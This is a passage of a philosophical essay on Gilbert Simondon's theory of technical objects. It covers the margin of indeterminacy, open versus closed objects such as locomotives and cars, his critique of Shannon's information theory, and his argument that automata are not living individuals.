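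Some accounts of Simondon's background make the objection look stronger than it is. Mills (2014), in *Gilbert Simondon*, credits cybernetics with a realistic and "non-deterministic" account of purposive causes. If "non-deterministic" meant that a self-regulating machine is not physically determined, the thermostat would be a counterexample, since its contact opens for ordinary physical reasons.

Simondon does not need such a strong claim. The margin means that the same machine would have operated differently if it had received a different signal, even if earlier causes fixed the signal it did receive. A set of railway points can send a train along either of two lines, even on a day when the timetable has already fixed the route. Counting the signal as part of the system leaves out the question of how the points would respond to a different signal, so it does not show that they are rigid.

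Simondon's idea of information also gives a reason to keep signal and machine separate. In a passage quoted in Digital Milieu's *The notion of information in Simondon*, he holds that information depends on the relation between source and receiver, and that neither can define it alone. Treating signal and machine as one system removes the relation that the margin is meant to describe.

This answer is convincing if there is a principled way to tell the machine from its input. One test is whether the input can change while the machine stays the same. The piano's owner can replace the roll and still have the same piano, but replacing the pins of a music box means making a new cylinder. The test works less well for music boxes that play interchangeable metal discs. A disc is as easy to change as a roll, but its projections drive the mechanism directly rather than through a relay, so it passes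 the test and still fails the condition about energy.

A machine's margin of indeterminacy also depends on the period considered. A player piano can play hundreds of tunes over a year, but during a single performance the roll fixes the notes. A claim about a machine's margin is therefore incomplete until it specifies what counts as the machine and over what time. Simondon does not specify these in the introduction to his 1958 book, where he writes as if the margin belonged to the machine alone, as its weight does.

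### Whether a margin has a size

Simondon ties a machine's degree of technicity to its margin, so he seems to think of the margin as a matter of degree, but he gives no unit for it in the introduction. An obvious candidate is Claude Shannon's measure from communication engineering, which counts a choice among *N* equally likely alternatives as log₂ *N* bits. By this measure, a thermostat that can be on or off has a margin of one bit. An exchange that can connect a caller to any of 10,000 subscribers has a margin of about 13 bits per call. A player piano with 88 notes, each of which can sound or not, has a margin of 88 bits at any moment.

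The measure even works for a triode, whose current varies continuously. If the signal ranges over one volt and noise blurs any difference smaller than a thousandth of a volt, the tube can distinguish about a thousand levels, or ten bits. Reducing the noise increases the number of levels, which confirms that noise and margin are different.

But a larger number does not mean a better machine. By this count the player piano far surpasses the telephone exchange, and Simondon probably would not have ranked them that way. If the pulses sent to the neon oscillator added thirty volts instead of five, they could light the lamp at any point in the cycle, and any stray pulse of that strength would upset the rhythm. The oscillator keeps time well with five-volt pulses because it is insensitive to them for most of each cycle. Simondon accordingly stresses that the indeterminacy must be localised.

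A count of bits also leaves out what a signal is about. A lathe could accept a tape with millions of positions and still be unable to detect a knot. One more bit, indicating that resistance has risen, might improve its work more than another million positions would. But deciding which signals matter requires some knowledge of what the lathe is for, and Simondon wanted to judge machines without reference to their use.

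Comparisons are safer between machines that do the same job. A pacemaker that senses the heart's own beats has a margin that a fixed-rate one lacks, at a point that affects how well the device works. The same comparison can be made between a lathe with a force sensor and one without. An engineer has no similar way to judge whether a pacemaker has a higher degree of technicity than a telephone exchange.

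## Machines that stay open to repair and alteration

Simondon's margin of indeterminacy concerns only how signals change what a machine does, without changing the machine itself. But people can also change the machine by replacing a worn part or adding a new one. Simondon discussed such changes in "Psychosociology of Technicity", a lecture course of 1960–61 that appears in the posthumous collection *Sur la technique* (Simondon, 2014), and again in *Technical Mentality*, an essay that Jean-Hugues Barthélémy and Vincent Bontems published in 2006. Both texts divide technical objects into open and closed ones, but no longer by their sensitivity to information.

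A closed object is complete when it is ready for sale. After that it can only wear out until someone breaks it up for parts. Manufacturers often enforce the closure with a guarantee that lapses if the owner breaks a seal or goes to an unapproved repairer. Simondon remarks that some manufacturers even advertise closure as a sign of perfection. An open object stays under construction, because its owner can maintain, complete and extend it. Simondon calls such an object neotenic, a biological term for animals that keep juvenile features as adults.

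In the earlier formula *y* = *f*(*c*, *s*), an open machine responds to changes in *s*, whereas people can change *c* in an open object and still call it the same object.

### The locomotive and the car

Simondon's main example of an open object is the steam locomotive. Engineers build it for periodic overhauls, in which a workshop takes it apart and repairs it piece by piece. The connecting rods and cranks are on the outside, so they can be checked without dismantling anything. If an axle bearing overheats, the crew usually notices before the damage is irreversible. The same fault in a car generally ends with the part seizing or breaking. In 1960, locomotives thirty or forty years old were common, and some seventy-year-old ones still moved wagons around stations.

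A car goes out of fashion before it wears out. Simondon attributes this to the fact that carmakers build first and look for a buyer afterwards. A railway company, by contrast, states its needs before the manufacturer builds the locomotive, and the manufacturer often remains involved as repairer and supplier of parts. The car buyer has no say in the mechanism and must accept or reject the car as a whole, so carmakers concentrate on what buyers notice. Simondon complains that they streamline the visible bodywork, neglect the underside, and leave the inside of the doors to rust.

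Comparing locomotives with cars does not isolate the effect of openness. A locomotive costs far more than a car, and railway companies had their own workshops, so they had good reason to keep old engines running even if repairs were awkward. *Technical Mentality* makes a better comparison, between passenger cars and lorries and tractors, which are close technical relatives of the car but become obsolete more slowly. This is good evidence about fashion but weak evidence about repair, since a haulier may not care how an old lorry looks. The car is also partly open. In the lecture course, Simondon admits that the latest models have replaceable cylinder liners and rubber suspension mounts at the points of greatest wear.

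### Separable parts and working thresholds

*Technical Mentality* sets out two principles for understanding technical objects. The first is that an object's parts are relatively detachable from the whole. Engineers design a machine knowing that someone will have to test it, repair it and perhaps replace entire sections. Simondon therefore rejects the comparison between a machine and a living body, and calls the closed industrial object "a false organism".

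He recommends the same piecemeal attitude towards failures. When airliners began to explode in flight, he writes, it was a gross mistake to condemn them as bad planes rather than look for the places where vibration and cabin pressure had fatigued the metal. Simondon names Boeings, but the story fits the British Comet, two of which broke up in 1954.

The other principle is that one must judge an object while it is working, because many machines work only beyond a certain threshold. Simondon's example is the ramjet of the French engineer René Leduc. An ordinary jet engine compresses incoming air with a rotating compressor, whereas a ramjet relies on the aircraft's forward speed to force air into the inlet and compress it. Burning fuel then heats the air, which leaves faster than it came in and pushes the aircraft forward. On the ground nothing compresses the air, so the ramjet is, in Simondon's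 words, "an absurd structure". Leduc's experimental aircraft had to launch from the back of a larger plane, and once it was fast enough, the engine could maintain the speed it needed to work.

Jean Guimbal's turbine for hydroelectric dams has a generator small enough to fit inside the water pipe, on the turbine's own shaft. There the flow cools it much better than air would. Without that cooling, a generator so small should burn out from its own current.

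A fuse combines the two principles. Suppose a motor draws four amperes and its wiring overheats at ten. The fuse has to carry four amperes indefinitely and melt well before the current reaches ten. After an overload, the owner fits another fuse of the same rating and the machine works as well as before. This is possible only if manufacturers make every fuse of that rating melt at the same current, so Simondon holds that stricter standardisation makes a machine more perfect.

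Simondon treats the fuse as a model for all open objects. The user keeps a durable part, while wear and breakage are confined to cheap, standard parts that industry supplies in quantity. The ideal closed object, by contrast, is like a carriage whose parts all wear out at the same moment, an image he takes from Wiener. Simondon also wants objects to allow for growth. He admires a monastery by the architect Le Corbusier because its plan already includes the line along which later builders can extend it.

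### Open in one way and closed in the other

A pacemaker that senses the heart's own beats is an open machine but a closed object. The manufacturer welds the metal case shut because body fluids would ruin the circuits. When the battery runs down, a surgeon replaces the whole unit. The seal has a technical purpose, unlike one that merely voids a guarantee when broken, but both prevent repairs to what is inside.

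Simondon describes small woodworking machines, sold to French amateurs, whose owners can replace the blades and bearings. Owners can also fit a surface planer, which flattens one face of a board, with an attachment for planing boards to an even thickness. But apart from its switch, the planer takes in no information, so it cannot adjust its cutter for a knot in the wood.

Simondon's argument against automatism in the introduction to *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958) concerns information. It does not show that automatic machines are hard to repair, and making them easy to repair would not answer it. But Simondon did think that openness to repair and openness to information belonged together. He blames culture for regarding the machine as a closed block, when it is open both to the elements that compose it, which spare parts can replace, and to the other machines in an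 ensemble, with which it exchanges signals.

The lecture course also connects automatism with closure. Simondon objects to the automatic choke, which adjusts the fuel mixture for a cold start, because the driver cannot take over if it fails. He objects to the missing crank for the same reason. He adds that the documents supplied with cars had become much less precise. However, a manufacturer could fit an automatic choke with a hand control and print a good manual, so automatism and closure are connected by commercial habit rather than technical necessity.

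### The conflict with concretization

In the 1958 book, Simondon seems to recommend the opposite of an open object. Concretization makes the parts of a machine depend on one another, and in *Genesis of the Technical Object* he describes the evolved object as tending toward "a closure of the system of causes and effects". The more jobs a part does, the harder it is to change without disrupting something else. The fins on a modern air-cooled engine, for example, also serve as ribs, so removing them would ruin the cylinder head as well as the cooling.

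Car bodies developed in the same way. Early cars had a separate chassis, on which a coachbuilder could mount almost any body. From the 1930s, many manufacturers replaced both with a single shell that encloses the passengers and carries the loads the chassis used to bear. This makes the car lighter and, in Simondon's sense, more concrete. But an owner can no longer have a different body fitted, and rust in the shell weakens the whole structure.

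Simondon's wording makes the conflict hard to explain away, because he also uses "open" to describe a defect. He calls an early form of the tetrode, a tube with four electrodes, "still too open, too abstract", because its design did not determine what happened to electrons that bounced off the anode. Engineers closed the design by adding another grid or by lining up the wires of the existing ones.

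He also reverses his judgement of craftwork. In 1958 he says a craftsman can always make a thing differently because its parts have no necessary relation, and he considers this a mark of a primitive object. In the lecture course he considers the same looseness a merit. Craftsmen join parts with pegs, wedges and bolts, which can be undone, and after haymaking they cut new teeth for a rake the same way they cut the first ones.

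### Coherence inside, openness outside

The texts can be reconciled if a concrete object is closed inside and open to what lies outside it. The history of the electron tube supports this. Users of the first triodes could adjust the amplification by changing the voltage that heated the cathode. In the pentode, a later high-gain tube, such a change would disrupt the whole operation, so this adjustment almost disappeared. But the grid that receives the signal no longer had other functions, and it controlled the current more effectively. By making the tube's internal relations stricter, engineers made it more sensitive to signals.

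Concretization is therefore compatible with a margin of indeterminacy, and can even increase the margin's effect. But this does not reconcile concretization with the open object, because people have to reach inside a machine to repair or alter it. The pentode's users lost a means of adjustment, and they could not open the glass to mend a broken filament.

### Durable parts and replaceable parts

Simondon's own solution, in the lecture course, is that industry moves concretization from the whole object to the standard part. A craftsman shapes each piece to fit its neighbours, so the piece fits only one object. In a factory, any four of 2,000 pistons will fit any of 500 engines, and engineers can study and improve the piston separately. The parts inside an electron tube can't be separated, but its owner can pull the whole tube out of its socket and plug in another. Television sets changed shape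 every few months, but most of the tubes and transformers inside them stayed the same for years.

Engineers call this kind of design modular, meaning that self-contained units meet at a few standard connections. Whether such an object is open depends on whether one looks at a single unit or the whole assembly. The pacemaker's case is sealed, but surgeons can often leave the old wires in the heart and plug them into a new unit.

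If only the parts become concrete, as in this solution, Simondon seems to have given up his claim that the modern engine as a whole is concrete. In the lecture course, he says that the industrial object as a whole is only an assembly, not an organism. In 1958 he had described the primitive engine in almost the same way, comparing its parts to people who work in turn without knowing one another.

A defender can save much of that claim by distinguishing between parts that need each other to work and parts that are permanently fixed to the machine. The fins and the cylinder head cannot work apart, but a mechanic can unbolt the whole ribbed head and fit an identical one, and the parts will interact as before. Simondon lays the groundwork for this answer in the 1958 chapter. He argues there that assembly lines became possible because technical objects had settled into stable types, and suppliers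 of spare parts need stable types too.

Concretization therefore leaves room for repair with identical parts, but less room for alteration. Anyone who reshapes the combustion chamber, for example, also has to change the spark timing. Peugeot, by contrast, could fit the last cars of its 203 model with a differential developed for the 403, because a differential meets the rest of the car at only a few points. Owners can most easily improve a machine where its parts affect one another least, which is where it is least concrete by Simondon's 1958 standard.

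Simondon advises designers to put the replaceable parts where wear is greatest or where the task varies. This is sensible when they can choose, but in a car with a single shell, the metal that rusts also holds the car together. An open object also needs skilled users and, as he stresses, a network of depots that stock its parts. If the manufacturer stops supplying the parts, the object may become closed even though its construction has not changed.

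Simondon's treatment of the fuse shows how far his standard had moved. In 1958 he did not count the safety relay on the X-ray tube as a step towards concretization. A fuse is also an added safety device, and it contributes nothing to the work while the machine runs normally, but he made it a model for the open object because it lets the machine recover completely from an accident. Ease of recovery is a good reason to value a design, but it does not follow from concretization, and engineers sometimes have to sacrifice one for the other. *Technical Mentality* mentions a right "degree of solidarity" between permanent and replaceable parts but does not explain how to find it.

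## Information as a change in the receiver

Simondon's case for open machines depends on what he means by information. He developed his own concept in his main thesis of 1958, a 1960 lecture and his 1962 paper for Royaumont, largely by criticizing the one communication engineers used.

### Shannon's measure

Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published his measure of information in 1948 for engineers who had to send messages over noisy lines. The simple count of log₂ *N* bits holds only for equally likely alternatives. When some are likelier than others, Shannon takes an average. If a source produces symbols with probabilities *p*, its entropy in bits per symbol is

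*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, since heads and tails each have a probability of ½ and −log₂ ½ is 1. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. Its rare tails are surprising, at 3.3 bits each, but its heads are largely expected, at 0.15 bits each. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

Noise reduces the amount of information that gets through. Suppose someone sends the results of fair coin tosses down a line that turns 11% of the heads into tails and 11% of the tails into heads. The receiver does not know which results are wrong. To correct them, the sender would have to supply a list of the errors, and a list in which each entry has an 11% chance of being an error has an entropy of 0.5 bits per toss. The line therefore carries only about half a bit per toss, rather than 0.89 bits. If it flipped half of the results,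 it would carry no information, although half of them would still be right by chance.

Engineers call the amount that gets through the mutual information between the signal sent, *X*, and the signal received, *Y*:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*).

Here *H*(*Y*), the entropy of what arrives, is 1 bit, and *H*(*Y* | *X*), the part that comes from noise, is 0.5 bits. Warren Weaver, who wrote a commentary on Shannon's theory, called the noisy part "spurious uncertainty" and the rest "desirable uncertainty" (Penas, 2024, *Technics as a Machine of Thought*).

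Shannon's measure leaves out the meaning of messages, which he called "irrelevant to the engineering problem" in a passage quoted in *Informational Ontology* (Iliadis, 2013). His reason was that engineers have to design a telephone line before anyone knows what people will say on it, so it has to work for every message they might choose. News of a birth and a string of random letters contain the same amount of information if they were equally probable. Weaver listed two problems that this leaves open: whether the symbols convey the intended meaning, and whether that meaning affects what the recipient does.

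Wiener used nearly the same mathematics as Shannon but thought of information as the opposite of entropy. A shuffled pack of cards can be in any of 52! orders, so reporting its order takes about 226 bits. If a pack is always in factory order, there is nothing to report. Shannon therefore assigns more information to the shuffled pack, while Wiener, who associates information with organisation, assigns more to the ordered one. The two usages are compatible, because a report that carries 226 bits also removes 226 bits of uncertainty, but they are easy to confuse. Digital Milieu's first note on the subject mistakenly describes information in Wiener's sense as a measure of disorder.

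### What Simondon objects to

Simondon raised one of his objections in the debate after his lecture to the Société française de philosophie on 27 February 1960. He said that if sand were poured on a table, transmitting the position of every grain would take more information than transmitting a page summarising the most advanced mathematics of the day. *Forma, informação, potenciais* (Simondon, 2017), a Portuguese translation, includes both the lecture and the debate.

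The arithmetic supports Simondon. If 10,000 grains lie on a grid of a million cells, reporting which cells hold a grain takes about 81,000 bits. A page of 3,000 characters takes 24,000 bits at eight bits a character, and less with compression. Simondon concludes that the theory does not distinguish significant from insignificant unpredictability. The number of bits describes the signal, and two signals with the same number of bits can affect a receiver in entirely different ways.

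Simondon also gives the example of a square. To send a picture of one, television equipment has to transmit millions of separate points, as many as for the grainy surface of a table. A few words giving the square's size and position on the page would work better, because the receiver already knows what a square is.

In his main thesis Simondon argues that information has to satisfy two opposed requirements. A signal has to be unpredictable, or it adds nothing, but it also has to fit something already present in the receiver. A signal that matches the receiver's structure completely is only an "external iteration of an internal reality", in Penas's translation, and the receiver cannot take in a signal that does not match at all. Someone looking at an accurate clock learns nothing from being told the time, and neither does someone told it in a language they do not know. Simondon thinks that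 engineers had described the need for novelty and neglected the need for fit.

In the 1962 paper, Simondon adds a condition on the receiver: anything can be one if it does not wholly determine the course of its own development. The receiver must have its own supply of energy for the change, but something from outside has to set the change off. A sender is optional, since random interference can trigger a radio receiver just as a broadcast can. A broadcast that reaches no receiver only loses its energy along the way. Simondon concludes that information is the operation in which something enters a system and transforms it, rather than a thing.

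Finally, Simondon distrusts the aim of perfect adjustment, which he thinks the theory encourages. Engineers send signals to make a receiver match a sender, and the closer the match, the less information the receiver needs. For example, an operator who has fully learned to run a machine needs very little information from it. Simondon argues that if psychologists adopted this scheme, they would have to treat perfect adjustment as the highest human achievement. He points to the electronic tortoises and foxes that cyberneticians had built, all of them designed to adjust to their surroundings. He thinks a human being must also be able to give up an adjustment that no longer works and find another.

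### Taking form

Simondon replaces the transmitted quantity with a process, the taking of form, which he sometimes spells "in-formation". He developed the idea against a scheme that goes back to Aristotle, in which an active form shapes passive matter. The standard illustration is a brick, with the mould supplying the form and the clay the matter. Jaramillo Amaya (2024), in *Sobre la noción de “información” en la filosofía de Gilbert Simondon*, follows Simondon's account of brickmaking. Someone must first prepare the clay so that it will spread evenly into every corner of the mould. The clay then pushes outwards, and the walls stop it without adding or removing energy. The brick gets its shape from the contact between clay and wall at every point, so the clay is not passive.

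In vision there is no mould. A person's eyes are about 6.5 centimetres apart, so each retina receives a slightly different image. The lines of sight to a point one metre away meet at an angle of 3.7 degrees, and those to a point two metres away at 1.9 degrees. The two images therefore cannot coincide for both points at once, and someone who simply laid one over the other would see double. Simondon calls such a mismatch between two things that belong together disparation, a term he takes from the study of vision.

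The visual system resolves the disparation between the two images by finding a third dimension. It uses the degree of mismatch as a measure of distance, so the difference that made the images incompatible becomes evidence for depth. Simondon stresses that the system does not keep only what the images have in common, which would give a poorer picture than either. Information in his sense is the discovery of a dimension that neither image contains alone and in which both make sense.

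Simondon's physical model is the growth of a crystal. A supersaturated solution holds more dissolved material than it could hold in the long run. It may stay liquid for months, but it is only metastable, meaning stable for now while holding unused potential. If someone drops in a seed crystal, the dissolved material begins to crystallise around it. Each new layer acts as a seed for the liquid next to it, until the whole solution has changed. Reusable hand warmers work in much the same way, and their heat comes from the liquid, not from whatever started the crystals growing.

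According to Simondon, a seed of a few molecules can produce a single crystal weighing several kilograms. The seed can be a different substance if it crystallises in the same system, and sometimes a speck of dust is enough. The same seed has no such effect in a weak solution. So whether the seed acts as information depends on the state of the liquid as well as the seed's own properties.

### The tension of information

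The example of crystals shows that a receiver has to be ready, but not why some seeds, or some ideas, have much wider effects than others. In the 1960 lecture, Simondon approaches this question through Gestalt psychology, whose founders studied how people perceive organised wholes. They explained a "good form" as the stable state into which a field of forces settles. Simondon asks his audience to imagine shaking the lecture room violently and then sealing it for a century. Whatever hung from the ceiling would fall, the batteries would run down and the temperature would even out. The room would then be in its most stable and most probable state, but nobody would call it a good form.

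Shannon's measure does not identify good forms either, as the heap of sand shows, so Simondon proposes to add a "tension of information" to the quantity of information. He borrows the idea from electricity, where energy depends on both the charge that flows and the voltage (*tension* in French) that drives it. His model for a good form is a capacitor, in which two metal plates face each other across an insulator. The closer the plates are, the more energy they can store, until the insulator fails and a spark jumps between them. A good form similarly holds together terms that almost contradict each other. The two retinal images fit this description well once vision has related them as depth.

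An engineer can compare two generators by how much resistance each can drive a given current through. Simondon would similarly compare forms by the variety of domains they organise. The tension of a scheme is its capacity to act as information for receivers that nobody has specified in advance. His example is the distinction between form and matter. He rejects it as an account of bricks but credits it with a high tension, because people in very different cultures have built on it for twenty-four centuries.

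### Signals and information in a machine

This theory explains why an open machine needs a margin of indeterminacy. A relay loses that margin if its contacts fuse. Telegraph pulses still reach its coil, and the entropy of the source is unchanged, since the sender still chooses among the same messages with the same probabilities. But the second circuit now stays on regardless of the pulses, so in Simondon's terms the relay receives signals but no information.

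Metastability explains the role of the machine's own energy supply. A supersaturated solution can respond to a seed only once, because crystallisation uses up its potential. In a triode, the energy comes from a supply outside the tube, so the tube is ready for the next signal as soon as it has responded to the last. Simondon calls this equivalent to permanent metastability. A machine of this kind can keep receiving information as long as it has power.

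The theory shows that a margin is necessary for information, but not that receiving information makes a machine better. For that, Simondon still needs his argument that a closed machine fails when circumstances change. A margin can also let in unwanted signals, as when a neighbour's remote control opens the wrong garage door.

In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*, Simondon sometimes sets a higher standard for receiving information. Jaramillo Amaya quotes a passage according to which machines only combine and modify forms, and a living being has to interpret their operation as information before another machine can use it. By that standard even a working relay receives no information. The definition in the 1962 paper is wider, since triodes and even solutions can satisfy it. The idea of an open machine depends on this wider definition, because otherwise no machine could be sensitive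 to information, and openness could not distinguish a good machine from a poor one.

### Whether the criticism is fair to Shannon

Shannon never claimed to measure meaning or effect, and Simondon mostly avoids faulting him for not doing so. In the 1960 lecture he calls the engineers' approach entirely legitimate in its own field and credits information theory with defining information by the relation between source and receiver. He objects to using the theory in psychology and sociology, where nobody can assume that the sender, the receiver and their shared code are fixed in advance.

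Iliadis therefore reads Simondon as extending Shannon's theory rather than opposing it. This is right about Simondon's general attitude. But Iliadis also holds that Simondon regarded information as an entity, much as Shannon and Wiener did, and disagreed with them only about the process it undergoes. That is hard to reconcile with the opening of the 1962 paper, where Simondon denies that information is a thing.

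Yuk Hui, who wrote the notes for Digital Milieu, is more critical. He accuses Simondon of conflating several concepts of information, and of describing Shannon's as the inverse of a probability when Shannon meant surprise. The second criticism is wrong. Because −log₂ *p* equals log₂ (1/*p*), an improbable message is a surprising one, and Simondon had the formula right. Hui also thinks Simondon's critique fits Wiener better than Shannon. This is true of the complaint about adjustment, but the heap of sand is a problem only for Shannon's usage, because a disorderly heap contains little information in Wiener's sense.

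Even Wiener had partly anticipated the point about receivers. In a 1950 book that Iliadis quotes, he wrote that what matters for action is the quantity of information that penetrates a device far enough to trigger a response, not the quantity sent. Simondon adds an account of the state the receiver has to be in.

### Mutual information

Shannon's theory already covers part of Simondon's case, because mutual information is zero in both of the situations that he says fail to inform. If a signal is wholly predictable, its entropy *H*(*X*) is zero, and so is the mutual information. The mutual information is also zero if the line is so noisy that what arrives has no connection with what the sender chose. An engineer can apply the same measure to the machine's response by calculating *I*(*s*; *y*) for the signal *s* and the operation *y*, which gives zero for the fused relay and a positive value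 for a working one. The minimum condition for a margin of indeterminacy can therefore be stated exactly in the theory that Simondon criticises, as *I*(*s*; *y*) > 0.

But mutual information does not resolve the objection about sand. Noise added during transmission lowers it, but the sand is random at the source, so a good camera would transmit the image faithfully and the mutual information would be very high. The measure also does not depend on the size or kind of effect a signal has. A signal that is equally likely to switch a pilot lamp on or off carries one bit, and so does a signal that is equally likely to open or close a floodgate.

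In binocular vision, someone who has the left eye's image can predict most of the right eye's, and much of what remains unpredictable depends on how far away things are. Shannon's measure can express how much the second image adds. Simondon is interested in how the visual system comes to treat the difference between the images as distance, which Shannon's measure does not explain.

### MacKay's account of the receiver

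In the 1950s, before Simondon gave his lecture, the British physicist Donald MacKay developed a theory of meaning centred on the receiver. For MacKay, the meaning of a message is the selection it makes among the receiver's states of readiness to act. Suppose a traveller in a station café hears that the train will leave from platform 4. The traveller may go on drinking coffee, but the announcement has made them ready to walk to platform 4 when the time comes. A repeat of the announcement has the same meaning but doesn't change the traveller's readiness again.

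MacKay's account answers most of the complaint that information theory neglects the receiver, and it handles the sand example better than mutual information does. A list of grain positions doesn't make most people readier to do anything, but it could matter a good deal to an engineer who studies how sand flows, so its significance depends on who receives it. Simondon would agree, since he told Hyppolite in the 1960 debate that language with no bearing on a problem that concerns us is as dead as grains of sand.

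Simondon's account still differs from MacKay's in two ways. MacKay's receiver has goals, whereas Simondon's concept also applies to things without goals, such as a supersaturated solution, so it covers more but explains less about meaning. And in MacKay's account a message selects among states already possible for the receiver, while Simondon also wants to explain how something new appears, as when two flat images together give depth. He does not get very far with this. When Hyppolite asked where the first seeds come from, Simondon admitted that he had not looked for the origin of forms, only for how they spread and organise a domain.

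### The dispute about noise

Commentators also disagree about whether noise is the opposite of information. Penas contrasts two recent interpretations. Cecile Malaspina thinks it absurd to equate information with certainty, because more uncertainty means more freedom of choice. In her view, noise is a background that already has some structure, and what counts as relevant within it varies with history. Luis Mérida objects to measuring information by uncertainty. He calls this "a nebulous subjective idealism" because it makes a physical quantity depend on what somebody does not know. He bases his reading of Simondon on devices like the triode, in which a signal and a structure govern a flow of energy.

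Penas praises Mérida's reading but is closer to Malaspina on noise. He points out that in a system far from equilibrium, a chance fluctuation can spread until it determines which new structure forms. Simondon's 1962 paper supports Penas here, because in it a speck of dust can start a crystal and random interference can trigger a receiver. The 1958 thesis was therefore too simple in treating pure noise as unable to inform. Noise and carefully composed messages alike fail to inform when there is no receiver they can tip from one state into another.

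### Whether tension can have a measure

Simondon admits in the 1960 lecture that only experience can measure the tension of information, at least for now. Measuring it is harder than this suggests, because he describes tension in two conflicting ways. He defines it by the open series of receivers that a scheme might affect, which makes it a property of the scheme. But he also says that it depends on the field to which the scheme applies, and that a seed too unlike its field has no tension in relation to it. If the second statement is right, a scheme has a separate tension for each field, and no single figure could represent them all.

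Simondon's historical example has a related weakness. In his theory, a form spreads because of both its tension and the energy stored in the domain that receives it. The distinction between form and matter may have lasted for twenty-four centuries because it is unusually fertile, or because churches and universities went on teaching Aristotle. Historians cannot separate these two factors by experiment, as a chemist can by putting different seeds into samples of the same solution.

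Psychologists could come closer by teaching the same problem to similar groups of students with different explanations, then counting how many unfamiliar problems each group can solve. That would measure something like an explanation's power to organise new domains. But the result would hold only for those students and those problems, and Simondon wanted a quantity that does not depend on specifying the receivers beforehand. The philosopher Jean Wahl raised a similar doubt in the debate, saying that people can recognise a good form only after it has proved to be one.

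Others in the audience suspected that the whole theory was a metaphor. Gabriel Marcel said that the term "difference of potential" has a precise meaning in physics but becomes suspect in psychology and sociology. Paul Ricœur doubted that a pattern taken from nature could explain human meaning, since people already need meaningful language to describe nature. Simondon replied that he was assuming a real process common to crystals, organisms and societies, and conceded that if no such process exists, his analogies are invalid. He called this assumption a postulate and gave no independent argument for it in the debate.

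The charge of metaphor is serious for Simondon's tension of information and for his comparison of societies on the eve of revolution to supersaturated solutions. It matters much less for machines, because an engineer can measure both the potential energy stored in a triode and the weak signal that releases it.

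## Why an automaton is not a living individual

By Simondon's wider definition, a relay can receive information just as an animal can. Cyberneticians had already proposed a closer likeness. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that machines and animals can both have purposes and that a single analysis covers them. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns, which would forecast where an aircraft would be when the shell arrived.

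The three men consider only what goes into an object and what comes out of it. They call behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards some final condition. A torpedo that steers towards its target meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its hands move towards no final position. They call purposeful behaviour teleological when negative feedback controls it. The torpedo steers to reduce the error *e* = *g* − *y*, where *g* is the goal and *y* is the state reached so far. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct its aim, so its strike is purposeful but not controlled by feedback.

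Their best evidence is that machines and people can fail in the same way. A torpedo that overshoots each time it corrects its course may swing more and more widely and miss. Similarly, when patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, lift a glass of water, the hand swings further and further as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and his co-authors suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in such movements. They admit that animals and machines differ greatly in structure, but they write that no qualitative difference requiring separate methods of study has appeared "so far".

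In the note on individuation that Alombert reprints, Simondon denies that an automaton can ever be the equivalent of an individual, by which he means a being that can call itself into question. He accepts that an automaton can be the functional equivalent of life, because life includes automatic functions such as homeostasis, which keeps body temperature and similar conditions within limits. *Cibernética y allagmática* traces his method of reasoning by analogy to equivalences of this kind between machines and animals.

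Automata are not all closed, so closure cannot be what distinguishes them from living individuals. Heredia quotes the historian Mathieu Triclot, who considers Simondon's attack on automata unfair to Wiener, whose automata always communicate with their surroundings. Heredia answers that Simondon was attacking the ideal of a self-sufficient automaton, not the machines that cyberneticians built. This is a good defence of the 1958 introduction but not of the note, where Simondon denies individuality even to a machine with the most perfect goal-directed mechanisms imaginable. Since the torpedo is open to signals from its target, he needs an argument about ends.

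### Revolt and conversion

Canguilhem (1992) recalls in *Machine and Organism* that Aristotle described the slave as an animate machine. Simondon uses the slave to make the opposite point, writing that the best calculating machine has a lower degree of reality than an ignorant slave because the slave can revolt, while the machine can only malfunction.

In Simondon's terms, a revolt reorganises goal-directed conduct, whereas a malfunction only disorders it, though a malfunction can look like a revolt. In October 1944 the American submarine *Tang* sank after a torpedo it had fired circled back and hit it. The torpedo ran in a circle presumably because its steering had failed, while a mutineer would have changed tactics if the crew had resisted.

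The example does not prove everything Simondon wants it to. A slave who has always wanted freedom and escapes while the guards are asleep has found an opportunity without changing ends. The escape shows that the slave's ends were never the master's. Simondon comes close to this point when he says that a machine has no real exteriority to people because it has no real interiority. But having ends of one's own is different from being able to change them, and most of the note is about changing them.

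Simondon uses the word "conversion" for a change of ends during a life. When a soldier becomes a pacifist, results that used to count as successes now count as failures. In the notation above, the soldier has replaced *g*, while the torpedo only reduces *e*. Simondon thinks even a machine that adjusts its own goal-directed mechanisms serves an end its builder chose.

### Learning and problems

Simondon contrasts *dressage*, the narrowing training by which such a machine adapts, with *apprentissage*, or learning, which makes a being better prepared for different environments. If someone blocks the left-hand passage in a maze, a rat that has learned the layout can take another route, while one that has only acquired the habit of turning left is lost.

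Simondon makes a similar contrast in the 1958 book's chapter on memory, which *The Secret Life of Machines* discusses. A recording machine takes in each new item the same way regardless of what it has already stored, whereas a living being's past experience becomes part of how it takes in new experience. Someone who has learned to read, for example, can hardly see a printed page as mere marks.

According to Simondon, learning also produces crises. A person takes in information that does not fit their present way of thinking and acting, and when too much of it accumulates, they have to reorganise themselves. This sudden reorganisation is a conversion. An automaton never reaches such a crisis, because its structure admits only information of a kind it can already handle.

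Simondon therefore distinguishes the questions a machine handles from the problems an individual faces. In a question, all the terms are of the same kind. An autopilot compares the aircraft's heading with the heading the pilot has set, and both are angles. In a problem, one of the terms is the person who has to solve it. Someone deciding whether to give up a career to care for a parent is choosing which goal to have, so they cannot just measure the distance to one. Simondon describes a conflict between two goals, one already part of the person's structure and the other emerging from information that the person cares about but does not yet understand. A machine's basic rules stay fixed while it runs, but Simondon thinks an individual's actions can change the rules it acts by.

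### Communities that behave like automata

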